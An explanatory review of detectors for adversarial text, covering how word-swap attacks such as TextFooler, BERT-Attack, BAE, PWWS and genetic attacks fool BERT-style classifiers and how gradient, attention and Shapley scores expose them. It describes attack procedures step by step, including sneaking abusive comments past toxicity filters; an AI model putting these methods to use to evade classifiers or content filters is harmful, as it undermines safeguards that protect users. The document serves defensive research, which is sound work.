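# Detecting adversarial text with sequence classifiers over word importance and sensitivity scores

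## What adversarial text is and why word scores might reveal it

An adversarial text is an input that someone has edited slightly so that a language model misclassifies it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. The edit can replace a word with a near-synonym or introduce a typo. Such edits work against models that classify film reviews, assign news stories to topics or filter spam. One family of defences leaves the attacked model unchanged and adds a second classifier. Its only input is a score for each word, which measures how much that word influences the first model, and it learns to distinguish edited texts from ordinary ones by the patterns in these scores.

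The attacked model is the *victim model*, the second classifier is the *detector*, and text that no attacker has edited is *benign*.

### What the attacker may do

*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) includes a film review that says "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and later calls the film a sick joke. The victim model correctly labels the review negative. Replacing "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly" changes the label to positive.

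An attack edits an original text x into x′ to change the output of a victim model F. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, call x′ a successful adversarial example if F classifies x correctly, F(x′) differs from F(x), and the pair passes every constraint that the attack imposes. The constraints are meant to rule out edits such as replacing "worst" with "best", which changes the meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require that people still assign the same label, that the meaning stay the same and that the text read naturally. Software can only check proxies for these requirements, usually a similarity score between the two sentences that must stay above a threshold.

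How vulnerable a model looks depends heavily on that threshold. Yoo and colleagues used the TextFooler attack on film reviews against BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, and it succeeded 99% of the time. A variant that raises the minimum sentence similarity from 0.84 to 0.98 and also tightens the limit on individual words succeeded 11% of the time.

Adversarial edits may also change a text's meaning. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) showed 100 adversarial reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, found a clearer drop for TextFooler. On three datasets, their annotators named the right sentiment for 90 to 96% of the original texts but only 79 to 83% of the edited ones. Some of the text that the literature calls "adversarial" is probably just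 text whose sentiment has become unclear.

The usual threat model is *black-box*, meaning the attacker can submit texts and see the predicted label and its confidence, but has no access to the victim model's architecture, parameters or training data. The defender runs the victim model, and so can inspect its internals and query it as often as the budget allows. In the standard tests, the attacker also knows nothing about the detector. An *adaptive attacker*, who does know about it, is harder to defend against.

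### The attacks in the tests

Three datasets appear repeatedly. IMDB contains positive and negative film reviews that average 215 words. Yelp contains positive and negative reviews of businesses, averaging about 152 words. AG News contains news items on four topics, averaging about 43 words.

TextFooler, the attack from Jin and colleagues, first deletes each word in turn and records how much the victim model's confidence in the correct label falls. Then, starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms for each word, drops those that have the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, and tries the rest. If any of them change the predicted label, the attack keeps the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers confidence most and moves to the next word. On IMDB, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to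 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words.

PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency) is a similar greedy search from 2019. Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) explain in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations* that the attack picks a word by combining two quantities: how much the best synonym would change the predicted probability, and how much replacing the word with an unknown-word marker changes it. The synonyms come from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of related words.

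Two attacks use BERT itself to propose replacements, so that the new word fits its context. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by hiding each one behind a placeholder, then takes BERT's most likely words for the chosen position while leaving the original word visible. It brought accuracy on IMDB reviews down to 11.4% by changing only 4.4% of the words, which is nine or ten words in a review of average length. BAE hides the word and has BERT fill the gap, or inserts a new word next to it. Garg and Ramakrishnan compare BAE with TextFooler on the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises". TextFooler turned it into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE's replacement mode produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". A detector that catches only sentences like TextFooler's is detecting bad English rather than adversarial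 text in general.

Genetic attacks instead evolve a population of altered texts. The one by Alzantot and colleagues starts from 60 copies of the text, each with one randomly chosen word swapped for a near-synonym. Copies that push the victim model closer to the wrong label are more likely to become parents. A child takes each word from one of its two parents and then receives a further swap. After at most 20 generations, the attack had fooled a sentiment model on 97% of reviews, changing 14.7% of the words. Some detector tests use a later version called IGA, the improved genetic algorithm. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still builds on the same loop of selection, recombination and mutation.

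All of these are *word-level attacks*. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, a *character-level attack* that scores words for influence and then makes small letter edits to the top-ranked ones. Spell checkers stop many of these edits, but they don't stop an attack that replaces "worst" with a correctly spelled word like "tough". Most work on detectors therefore concentrates on word swaps.

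### Detection and its alternatives

*Adversarial training* adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the victim model's training data. Early results were modest. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT this way on short film reviews, and its accuracy under a fresh attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews and saw no benefit on the test set, even though the retrained model classified the adversarial reviews in its training data almost perfectly. Yoo and colleagues point out that adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on benign text.

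*Certified robustness* aims to prove that no combination of substitutions from a fixed set can change the prediction for a given text. This is a much stronger guarantee, but it applies only to substitutions in that set, so a proof about listed synonyms does not cover an inserted word or a misspelling.

A detector does less than either. It flags suspected adversarial text without changing the victim model's weights or recovering the correct label. This is enough for some purposes. A company that counts opinions in thousands of reviews would rather discard a manipulated review than correct it, since the attacker is not one of the customers whose opinions it wants. However, it will also discard some honest reviews that the detector flags by mistake.

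### Why the edits should show

The central hypothesis is that measuring each word's influence on the prediction should make an attacker's substitutes stand out. An attacker changes as few words as possible, so those few must have enough influence to make the prediction wrong.

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, before converting the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit wins. For the original "worst trash" review, the logits were 3.44 for negative and −3.46 for positive. Removing "worst" shrank them to 1.68 and −1.75, but the review was still clearly negative because "trash" and "sick joke" are also evidence for that label. The edited review scored −1.85 for negative and 2.17 for positive. Removing only "tough" changed the logits to 2.14 and −1.50, which restored the correct label. Benign text usually contains redundant evidence for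 its label, whereas the wrong label on an edited text depends on a couple of words, and the rest of the text still supports the correct one.

Most of the attacks also start by looking for these words. TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and DeepWordBug all rank words by influence before changing any. The ranking makes TextFooler much more effective. When Jin and colleagues had it change the same share of words at random positions, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when it used the ranking. These attacks therefore use nearly the same scores as the detector. The genetic attack is an exception because it picks positions at random, but the swaps it keeps must still shift the prediction.

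Benign texts also have influential words. Li and colleagues concluded from their own attack that victim models classify long reviews based on a handful of words. A large spike in the scores therefore does not prove that a text is adversarial, and the detector has to learn which kinds of spike are suspicious.

The other complication is that the whole edited text may be fragile, with the swapped words only its most fragile part. Removing the unchanged word "absolutely" cut the winning margin from 4.02 to 0.79 in the edited review, but only from 6.89 to 6.86 in the original. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) hid words one at a time and measured how far the text's *embedding* moved. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word or a whole text internally. Across their experiments, the embedding moved about 1.9 times as far for adversarial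 texts as for benign ones. The ratio was almost the same whether they hid words chosen at random (1.88) or the most influential words (1.93).

That result fits general fragility better than the idea that a few words are responsible. Location still seems to help the detector, though. For TextFooler attacks on Yelp reviews, with RoBERTa as the victim model, detection accuracy was 77.4% with random words and 89.9% with words ranked by influence. Both versions of the hypothesis are probably true to some degree, and a sequence of scores can carry both signals.

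### From image detectors to GPS

The idea came to text from computer vision. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) computed Shapley values for the internal layers of an image classifier. Shapley values were developed in game theory to divide a payout fairly among players, and here they measure how much each part of the network contributes to a prediction. A second network, trained on these values, learned to separate normal images from adversarial ones. Huber and colleagues later applied the same method to text, computing Shapley values for words.

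Mozes and colleagues described the first strong detector for word swaps, FGWS, in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020). They noticed that attackers tend to replace common words with rarer ones, so FGWS replaces each rare word in the input with its most frequent near-synonym and runs the victim model again. If confidence in the original prediction drops by more than a set threshold, FGWS flags the text. The method is simple and needs no trained classifier, but it relies on attackers choosing rare words. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of benign texts, Yoo and colleagues found that FGWS caught 88.2% of PWWS attacks on IMDB reviews but only 62.1% of BAE attacks, whose replacements are less unusual.

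Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR) dropped the assumption about rare words. Mosca and colleagues remove each word in turn, record the margin by which the original prediction still outscores the alternatives, and give the sorted margins to a trained classifier. TextShield, which Shen and colleagues published in 2023, uses gradients instead. A gradient measures how fast the model's output, or its error, changes as the numbers representing a word change. TextShield computes four kinds of gradient-based score and feeds them to four recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

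GPS, Tuck and Verma's method, combines the two approaches. It ranks words by an *importance score*, hides the top 20 one by one to get a *sensitivity score* for each, and arranges both scores in the order the words appear in the text. A recurrent network then classifies the resulting sequence, called a *trace*. The trace preserves the positions of the influential words, which WDR loses by sorting.

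### Counting hits and false alarms

Every detector makes two kinds of mistake, and a single number can hide either. Suppose a detector processes 500 adversarial and 500 benign texts, with these invented results:

| | Flagged as adversarial | Passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial text | 425 | 75 |
| Benign text | 50 | 450 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all texts that the detector classifies correctly (875 of 1,000, or 87.5%). *Recall*, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of adversarial texts that it catches (425 of 500, or 85%). *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct (425 of 475, or 89.5%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign texts that it wrongly flags (50 of 500, or 10%). *F1* combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low; here it is 0.87.

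Precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are, while recall and the false-positive rate do not. Yoo and colleagues tested their own detector on the strict variant of TextFooler, and when the adversarial share fell from about half of the texts to about a tenth, F1 dropped from 95.0% to 73.7% while recall stayed at 98.8%. Most published scores come from evenly balanced test sets, so they overstate the precision and F1 a detector would achieve on a stream of mostly non-adversarial text. The 10% false-positive rate in that benchmark is also generous, and the benchmark paper says the field should tighten it.

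### The task in order

Mosca and colleagues and Huber and colleagues build their detectors in nearly the same sequence. With the tests added, the work runs as follows:

1. Train or obtain the victim model, and collect benign texts of the kind it will meet.
2. Attack the victim model, and label the resulting texts adversarial and the untouched ones benign.
3. Score the words of every text for importance, sensitivity or both.
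4. Turn the scores into traces of a uniform format that a classifier can take.
5. Train the detector on the labelled traces.
6. Set the threshold for a flag, then measure recall, false alarms and running time on texts that the detector has not met.
7. Repeat the test with attacks, datasets and victim models absent from training, and with an attacker who knows of the detector.

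## Assembling labelled examples

Real adversarial texts are scarce, so researchers make their own by attacking the victim model. How they choose, filter and split these texts affects what the detector learns and how reliable its test scores are.

### Generating the attacks

Open-source toolkits such as TextAttack and OpenAttack automate most published attacks, though not always reliably. Xie, Brophy and colleagues tried every method in both toolkits for *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2022). Only 8 of TextAttack's 16 methods and 4 of OpenAttack's 13 consistently fooled their models without crashing.

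The usual procedure starts with texts from the victim's test set, since the victim may be unusually confident about texts it trained on. The attack runs only on texts that the victim classifies correctly. The researcher keeps an edited text only if the edit changes the predicted label. These edited texts form the adversarial half of the data, and unedited texts form the benign half.

To decide how many texts to attack, Yoo and colleagues divide the number of adversarial examples they want by the product of the attack's success rate and the victim model's accuracy. BERT classifies 91.9% of IMDB reviews correctly, so at TextFooler's 99% success rate, 2,000 adversarial reviews require about 2,200 originals. TextFooler's strict variant succeeds only 11% of the time, so it would need nearly 20,000. It is also slow, taking up to 44 hours for 5,000 IMDB examples.

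BERT-Attack considers up to 48 replacements for each piece of a word, so a word that the model splits into four pieces can have 48⁴ candidates, or more than five million. Tuck and Verma therefore used a version that swaps whole words.

Discarding failures also changes which texts are in the adversarial half. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) allowed each attack 500 queries per text. Several attacks then failed on texts of more than 1,000 words, and the genetic attack IGA never succeeded on IMDB. If the benign half is a random sample, it will contain more long texts than the adversarial half. GPS traces have one position per word, so a detector could use length to tell the halves apart without learning anything about editing.

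The abusive comments in the same dataset have a similar problem. Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments that the victim model had recognised as toxic, because an attacker is more likely to want to get abuse past a filter. They drew the clean examples at random from the test set. Every non-toxic comment in the data is therefore a clean example, and a detector that takes the text as input could get some of its accuracy by recognising non-toxic comments. Drawing the clean examples from the same pool of texts as the attacked ones would avoid both problems.

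### Four recipes

Tuck and Verma built a separate dataset for each of the 18 combinations of three source datasets, three attacks and two victim models. Each contains 5,000 training texts, half of them adversarial, and 1,000 test texts. They held back part of the training data for validation, but the paper gives the share as 20% in one place and 10% in another.

*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,000 successful adversarial sentences per class, drawn equally from each attack, and added the same number of benign sentences. It split the total 7:2:1 into training, development and test sets. If "class" means the victim model's output label, a two-label dataset such as IMDB yields 8,000 sentences, 5,600 of them for training. The main evaluation used another 1,000 adversarial sentences per attack, none of which overlapped with the training data.

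Mosca and colleagues trained WDR on a smaller balanced set of 3,000 texts. Huber and colleagues, whose detector uses Shapley values, ran PWWS once on each text and split the results 80/20. Their datasets varied greatly in size. The table lists their best F1 scores alongside the typical text lengths that Yoo and colleagues give for the same sources. SST-2 consists of very short passages from film reviews.

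| Dataset | Labelled texts | Median length in words | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100,000 | 44 | 0.91 |
| IMDB | 3,580 | 161 | 0.96 |
| SST-2 | 3,162 | 16 | 0.77 |
| Yelp | 940 | 152 | 0.94 |

The largest dataset did not produce the best detector. Text length seems to matter more here than the number of texts, probably because a long review gives the detector more words to compare, but four datasets are too few to be sure. The Yelp score also has a margin of error of three or four percentage points in either direction, because the test set was only 188 texts, a fifth of the 940.

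### How many examples are enough

Huber and colleagues trained detectors on subsets of increasing size, from 100 to 10,000 examples. F1 levelled off at about 3,000 examples for a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) and about 4,000 for a small neural network. They describe the examples as IMDB reviews in the text but as AG News in the figure's caption. The caption must be right, because the IMDB set had only 3,580 examples.

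In TextShield, performance rose with the number of adversarial sentences per class but barely improved beyond 2,000. This result is harder to interpret because Shen and colleagues measured how often the whole system's final label was right. The system includes a corrector, which replaces suspicious words with common synonyms and runs the victim model on the text again. The levelling-off could therefore reflect the limits of the corrector rather than the detector.

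Together, the two studies suggest that a few thousand examples are enough to train a small detector to recognise the kinds of attack in its training data. Neither curve shows how many examples it would need to detect other kinds.

### Originals and their edited twins

An adversarial review usually shares more than 90% of its words with the original. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier is tested on a near-copy of a training example.

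This leakage can raise or lower the test score, depending on the labels. Suppose the training set contains a benign review and the test set contains its adversarial version. A detector that has memorised the review will lean towards "benign" and misclassify the adversarial version. Memorisation helps when the two sets contain different attacks' edits of the same review, such as TextFooler's version in the training set and PWWS's in the test set, because both are labelled "adversarial".

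The remedy is to split the original texts first and keep every version of a text in the same subset. Asthana and colleagues do this, using 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Huber and colleagues describe an 80/20 split but don't mention keeping versions of the same text together. Shen and colleagues rule out overlap between training and test data but don't say whether that covers two versions of the same original.

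Yoo and colleagues describe two ways to draw the test data. In one, the benign and adversarial examples come from separate sets of originals, so there are no twins. In the other, both come from the same originals, so each adversarial text appears alongside its twin. Their detector performed almost identically in the two cases, with F1 scores of 93.5% and 93.2% for TextFooler attacks on IMDB reviews with BERT as the victim. This is only weak evidence that twins are harmless for GPS or TextShield, because Yoo's detector never trains on adversarial examples and so cannot memorise twins. It learns what ordinary text looks like inside the victim model and flags anything unusual.

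Pairing still helps when the split is done properly. Both halves cover the same topics and have nearly the same lengths, so the detector has fewer irrelevant differences to learn from.

### Successful attacks are also mistakes

When the dataset includes only successful attacks, the victim model misclassifies every adversarial example but classifies most benign ones correctly. A detector could then score well by recognising the victim model's mistakes, without learning anything specific to edited text.

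A detector could score well just by flagging the classifier's mistakes. BERT classifies 94.2% of AG News items correctly. On 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 benign items, a hypothetical detector that flagged every item BERT gets wrong and passed the rest would catch all 1,000 attacks and wrongly flag 58 benign items, for an accuracy of 97.1%. GPS, using gradients to rank words, scored between 83.9% and 88.7% on word-level attacks on AG News across different victim models. No real detector recognises mistakes perfectly, but scores like these don't rule out that it is partly relying on them.

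Low confidence in the victim model's prediction is a related shortcut. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so the model often assigns the new label with low confidence. Its confidence can also be low on benign texts that are ambiguous or sarcastic.

Catching ordinary mistakes is useful to an operator who wants to know when to distrust the victim model's label, but not to one who discards flagged reviews as manipulation.

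Several controls would separate the explanations:

- Benign texts that the victim misclassifies. If the detector flags these far more often than other benign texts, it is at least partly an error detector. AG News has 7,600 test items, so BERT's mistakes would supply about 440 of them.
- Benign texts that the victim classifies correctly but with low confidence, matched to the confidence of the adversarial examples.
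- Texts with harmless synonym swaps or typos that leave the prediction unchanged. These would show whether the detector reacts to editing as such.
- Failed attacks, which an attacker has edited but the victim still classifies correctly.

Yoo and colleagues come closest to running these tests. Their benign samples include unaltered texts that the victim model misclassifies, but they don't report a separate false-positive rate for those texts. Shen and colleagues and Huber and colleagues don't report one either. Huber and colleagues found that adding the victim model's predicted class to their detector's input made no difference, but the class alone doesn't show whether the prediction is wrong.

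Yoo and colleagues also tested their detector with failed attacks included among the adversarial examples. Performance changed little for TextFooler and PWWS, because those attacks almost never fail. It dropped sharply for BAE and the strict variant of TextFooler, which fail often. The drop may mean that the detector mainly responds to successful deception, but some failed attempts are also nearly identical to the original text, which makes them hard for any detector to catch. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with a detector trained on word scores and report results for failed attacks separately by number of words changed.

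### Edits that change the true label

In one example from Asthana and colleagues, IGA changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The victim model's prediction changed from negative to positive, which was correct for the new wording.

Shen and colleagues sampled 200 adversarial sentences and checked whether the attacks had preserved the true label. The genetic attack preserved it in 96.4% of cases, PWWS in 95.0%, IGA in 94.3% and TextFooler in 93.0%. It is unclear from the paper whether they sampled 200 sentences in total or 200 for each attack.

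Asthana and colleagues ran a larger check and got a much worse result. Five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 edited texts on a scale from 1 to 5, and a label counted as preserved if the median rating was on the correct side of 3. Overall, 67.6% of labels were preserved. The figure was about 81% for abusive comments but only 48.3% to 52.4% for the three sentiment datasets.

Part of the gap probably comes from the method. For a positive or negative text, a median of exactly 3 counted as a changed label, so the check treated text that had only become vague as if its meaning had flipped. Crowd workers also disagree with the official labels of some unedited texts, as the annotators for BAE did. The datasets and most of the attacks differed too. Even so, I find 93% optimistic for automatically generated attacks on sentiment.

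 A safer assumption is that the rate varies widely with the attack and the dataset, so each new collection needs its own check.

Stricter similarity limits should preserve more labels, but they make more attacks fail. It is easier to have people read a random sample from each attack and dataset, along with some unedited texts for comparison, and to report detection scores separately for the edits that preserved the label.

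### Public benchmarks

Researchers can use two public collections instead of generating every example themselves. Yoo and colleagues released adversarial examples for four datasets (IMDB, AG News, SST-2 and Yelp), four attacks (TextFooler, its strict variant, PWWS and BAE) and four victim models. Their code draws test sets with or without twins. They also fix the false-positive rate at 10% when comparing recall and F1, and average over three random samples. Detectors tested this way are compared on the same edits at the same false-positive rate, which is rarely true of scores from separate papers.

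The Text Classification Attack Benchmark (TCAB), introduced by Xie and colleagues, is much larger. The later version that Asthana and colleagues describe contains about 1.5 million successful attacks, generated by running twelve attack implementations against three victim models on six datasets of sentiment and abusive language. The benchmark has a standard training, validation and test split, and labels each text with the attack that produced it, so researchers can also train models to identify the attack. The training and validation sets are public, and the test set is available on request.

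Neither collection contains ready-made traces for every kind of detector. Word scores come from running the victim model on the text, so a researcher needs the exact model that the attack fooled, including its weights. A company protecting its own classifier will still have to attack it to get labelled examples.

TCAB also provides a baseline. Asthana and colleagues trained a BERT model to detect attacks on RoBERTa from the text alone. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, ranged from 87.1% to 93.9% across the six datasets. Adding features of the text, its fluency and RoBERTa's internal responses raised the IMDB figure from 93.9% to 97.3%, but did not help on SST-2. Those features included word-level scores, which Xie and colleagues condensed into averages, variances and quantiles instead of keeping them as a sequence. A trace-based detector should therefore outperform a text-only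 model on the same examples before its accuracy is credited to the traces.

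## Scoring words with gradients, attention and Shapley values

Researchers developed most importance scores to explain a model's predictions. A detector only needs scores that differ between edited and benign text, whether or not they explain the prediction well. A theoretically sound score can therefore be less useful for detection than one with known faults.

The victim model splits a text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Most of the scores below measure how the prediction depends on those numbers, so the defender needs access to the model's weights and internal values (*white-box* access).

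### The plain gradient

Let F(X) be the victim model's confidence in the label it predicts for text X, and let wᵢ be the embedding of word i. The gradient ∂F/∂wᵢ has one entry per embedding dimension, so the defender has to reduce it to one number per word. Shen and colleagues average the entries and take absolute values, but it is unclear from their formulas which they do first. If they average first, a word whose gradient has entries 3 and −3 gets a score of zero.

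GPS avoids this problem by taking the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For word k, Tuck and Verma compute

αₖ = Σⱼ ‖∂ℓ/∂eⱼ‖

where j runs over the word's tokens, eⱼ is a token's embedding and ℓ = −log F(X) is the cross-entropy loss for the predicted label.

Two side effects of this formula could help a detector for reasons unrelated to influence. Because the formula adds up tokens, a word that the model splits into four pieces tends to score higher than a word it keeps whole. Rare words and misspellings split most often, and attackers tend to introduce both. The loss also makes the scores depend on confidence. For a model with two labels, the length of the loss gradient equals (1 − F) times the length of the gradient of the logit margin. The factor is 0.01 at 99% confidence and 0.4 at 60%. It doesn't change the ranking of words within a text, but every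 score can be many times larger when confidence is low. Many successful attacks result in low confidence, which the size of the scores can reveal.

The best-known fault of the plain gradient is *saturation*. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changed the output. A review full of strongly negative words can saturate a sentiment model in the same way, so that a small change to any one word barely changes the output.

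### Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation

*Backpropagation* computes a network's gradients by working back from the output through the layers. Guided backpropagation changes the rule at each ReLU unit. If z is the unit's input and g is the gradient arriving from the layer above, the ordinary rule passes g back when z > 0 and passes zero otherwise. The guided rule also requires g > 0, which discards evidence against the prediction. Guided backpropagation has the same saturation fault as the plain gradient. It is also designed for ReLU units, whereas BERT uses a smoother function called GELU, and Shen and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the method.

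Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) shares out the output score itself. In its simplest form, a unit j with relevance Rⱼ divides it among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ / Σₕ cₕⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is the activation of input i times the weight of its connection to j. If a unit has relevance 10 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 2, the inputs receive relevance 6 and 4. Shen and colleagues describe a variant that compares the text with a neutral reference input, such as all-zero embeddings, but give no formula.

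LRP scores depend partly on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks with identical outputs for every input can receive different LRP scores, although their gradients are the same. An operator who rebuilds a victim model could therefore change the LRP scores the detector receives without changing any prediction.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid saturation by adding up gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, usually all-zero embeddings, to the actual input x:

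IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the saturated example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the scores for all inputs add up to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 evaluations.

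They also prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs choose the type of method in advance, so integrated gradients still depends on assumptions. The baseline is another assumption. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero, but a sentiment model's two confidences always add up to 1, so no baseline can bring both near zero.

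Unlike the original formula, TextShield's moves only word i from zero to its real embedding and leaves the other words in place. Summed over the embedding's dimensions, the integral then equals the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence with that word's embedding set to zero. If the code follows the formula, TextShield's "integrated gradient" is therefore a score from hiding a word, and could be computed without gradients by running the model one extra time per word.

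### Attention rollout and Grad-SAM

Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and its relatives, update each token's representation by mixing in information from other tokens. The *attention weights* determine how much each token takes from each of the others. Each layer has several *heads*, each with its own set of weights. After a few layers, every representation combines information from many tokens, so we can learn little about the original words from the weights in a late layer.

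Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed *attention rollout* to trace the weights back to the input. For each layer they average the heads into a matrix W and compute A = 0.5W + 0.5I. The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which carries each token's old representation forward. For a 12-layer model they then multiply

R = A₁₂ · A₁₁ · … · A₁

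The entry in row i and column j estimates how much information from input token j reaches output token i. GPS sums each column to score an input token, then adds the scores of a word's tokens to score the word.

The GPS paper prints the product in reverse order, with the first layer on the left. Matrix multiplication depends on order, so this product describes a network with its layers reversed. This may be only a misprint, but anyone reproducing the weak GPS results for attention should check the code first.

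*AtMan* (2023) points out that rollout also ignores the model's output, so a word scores the same whether it supports the predicted label or opposes it. Rollout also leaves out everything the layers do apart from attention. Abnar and Zuidema compared it with gradients using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.54 for a small model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, but only 0.13 for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on 100 film-review passages.

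Grad-SAM adds the missing link to the prediction. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the predicted label's logit with respect to that weight, so a weight counts only if changing it would affect the prediction. In GPS, the score of word k is

αₖ = Σⱼ Σᵢ mean(∇A ⊙ A)ᵢⱼ

where A now holds the unmodified attention weights of one head, ⊙ multiplies matching entries and the mean runs over all heads and layers. The index i runs over every token and j over the tokens of word k. The products keep their signs, so positive and negative ones can cancel.

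### Shapley values and DeepSHAP

A Shapley value measures how much the output changes when a word joins a subset of the other words, averaged over all possible subsets. With n words, the value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where S runs over every subset that leaves out word i, |S| is its size and f(S) is the output when only those words are present. The first bracket makes the result equal to the average over every order in which the words could join.

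Sundararajan and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. Let f(x₁, x₂) be the smaller of two inputs, which start at 0 and end at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3:

- If x₁ joins first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0. Adding x₂ then raises the output to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit.
- If x₂ joins first, the output again stays at 0, and x₁ gets all the credit when it joins.

Averaging gives x₁ and x₂ a score of ½ each. Integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path and the output depends only on it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. The difference would matter for a detector when two swapped words change the label only in combination, because Shapley values share the credit between them, whereas integrated gradients may give most of it to one.

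Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for real text. Huber and colleagues cut or pad every text to 100 words, so each word's exact value would depend on 2⁹⁹ subsets of the other words. They instead use DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by comparing the network's activations on the text with those on reference texts and passing the differences back through the layers. It scores each word for each possible label, so a news item with four possible topics yields 400 numbers. The scores show how the words move the model's prediction away from its average. In one negative IMDB review, they lowered it from about 0.48 to 0.01, on a scale where 1 is positive.

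Huber and colleagues also projected the AG News scores onto a two-dimensional map. Benign items formed four clusters, one per topic, while most adversarial items gathered in a fifth cluster regardless of their original topic. This is strong visual evidence that the scores of adversarial items differ, but the map doesn't show whether editing or misclassification causes the difference. Although they call their detector model-agnostic because it makes no assumption about the victim model, DeepSHAP needs access to the victim's internals. They tested only a recurrent victim, not a transformer.

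### Access and cost

| Score | What the defender needs | Work per text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Weights and a modified backward pass | One forward and one backward pass |
| LRP | Weights and a rule for every type of layer | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | Typically 20 to 300 gradient evaluations |
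| Attention rollout | Attention weights | One forward pass and some matrix products |
| Grad-SAM | Attention weights and their gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
| DeepSHAP | Weights and a set of reference texts | Forward and backward passes for each reference text |
| Sampled Shapley values | Queries only | One query per word for each sampled order |

A forward pass runs the model once on the text, and a backward pass computes the gradients. Grad-SAM can use a lot of memory because it needs a gradient for every attention weight, and a 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer has about 38 million of these weights for a text of 512 tokens. Sampled Shapley values can require the most computation. According to *AtMan*, SHAP needs several hundred thousand forward passes on large language models.

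The choice of scoring method barely affects the speed of GPS. Tuck and Verma found that the running times of plain gradients, rollout and Grad-SAM usually differed by 0.001 to 0.005 seconds per text.

### TextShield's argument for saliency

Shen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that attackers change the words with the largest gradients, which they call the most *salient* words:

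1. The attacker wants the wrong label, and so looks for an edited text that minimises a loss L, which is low when the model predicts that label.
2. An attacker who follows gradients moves each embedding a small step r in the direction that lowers the loss: wᵢ′ = wᵢ − r · ∂L/∂wᵢ.
3. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂F) · (∂F/∂wᵢ), where F is the confidence in the original label. The first factor is the same for every word and the second is the word's saliency, so the most salient words move furthest.

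The algebra works for a model with two labels, but a detector faces a different situation. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they treat embeddings as continuous, whereas a real attacker has to choose an actual word. The attacker leaves a salient word unchanged if it has no suitable synonym.

A bigger problem is that the gradient in step 3 comes from the benign text, but the detector has only the edited text, where every gradient may have changed. In the saturated network, for example, the gradient is 1 at x = 0, so an attacker has good reason to change x. Once x reaches 2, the gradient is 0, so the edited input is not salient.

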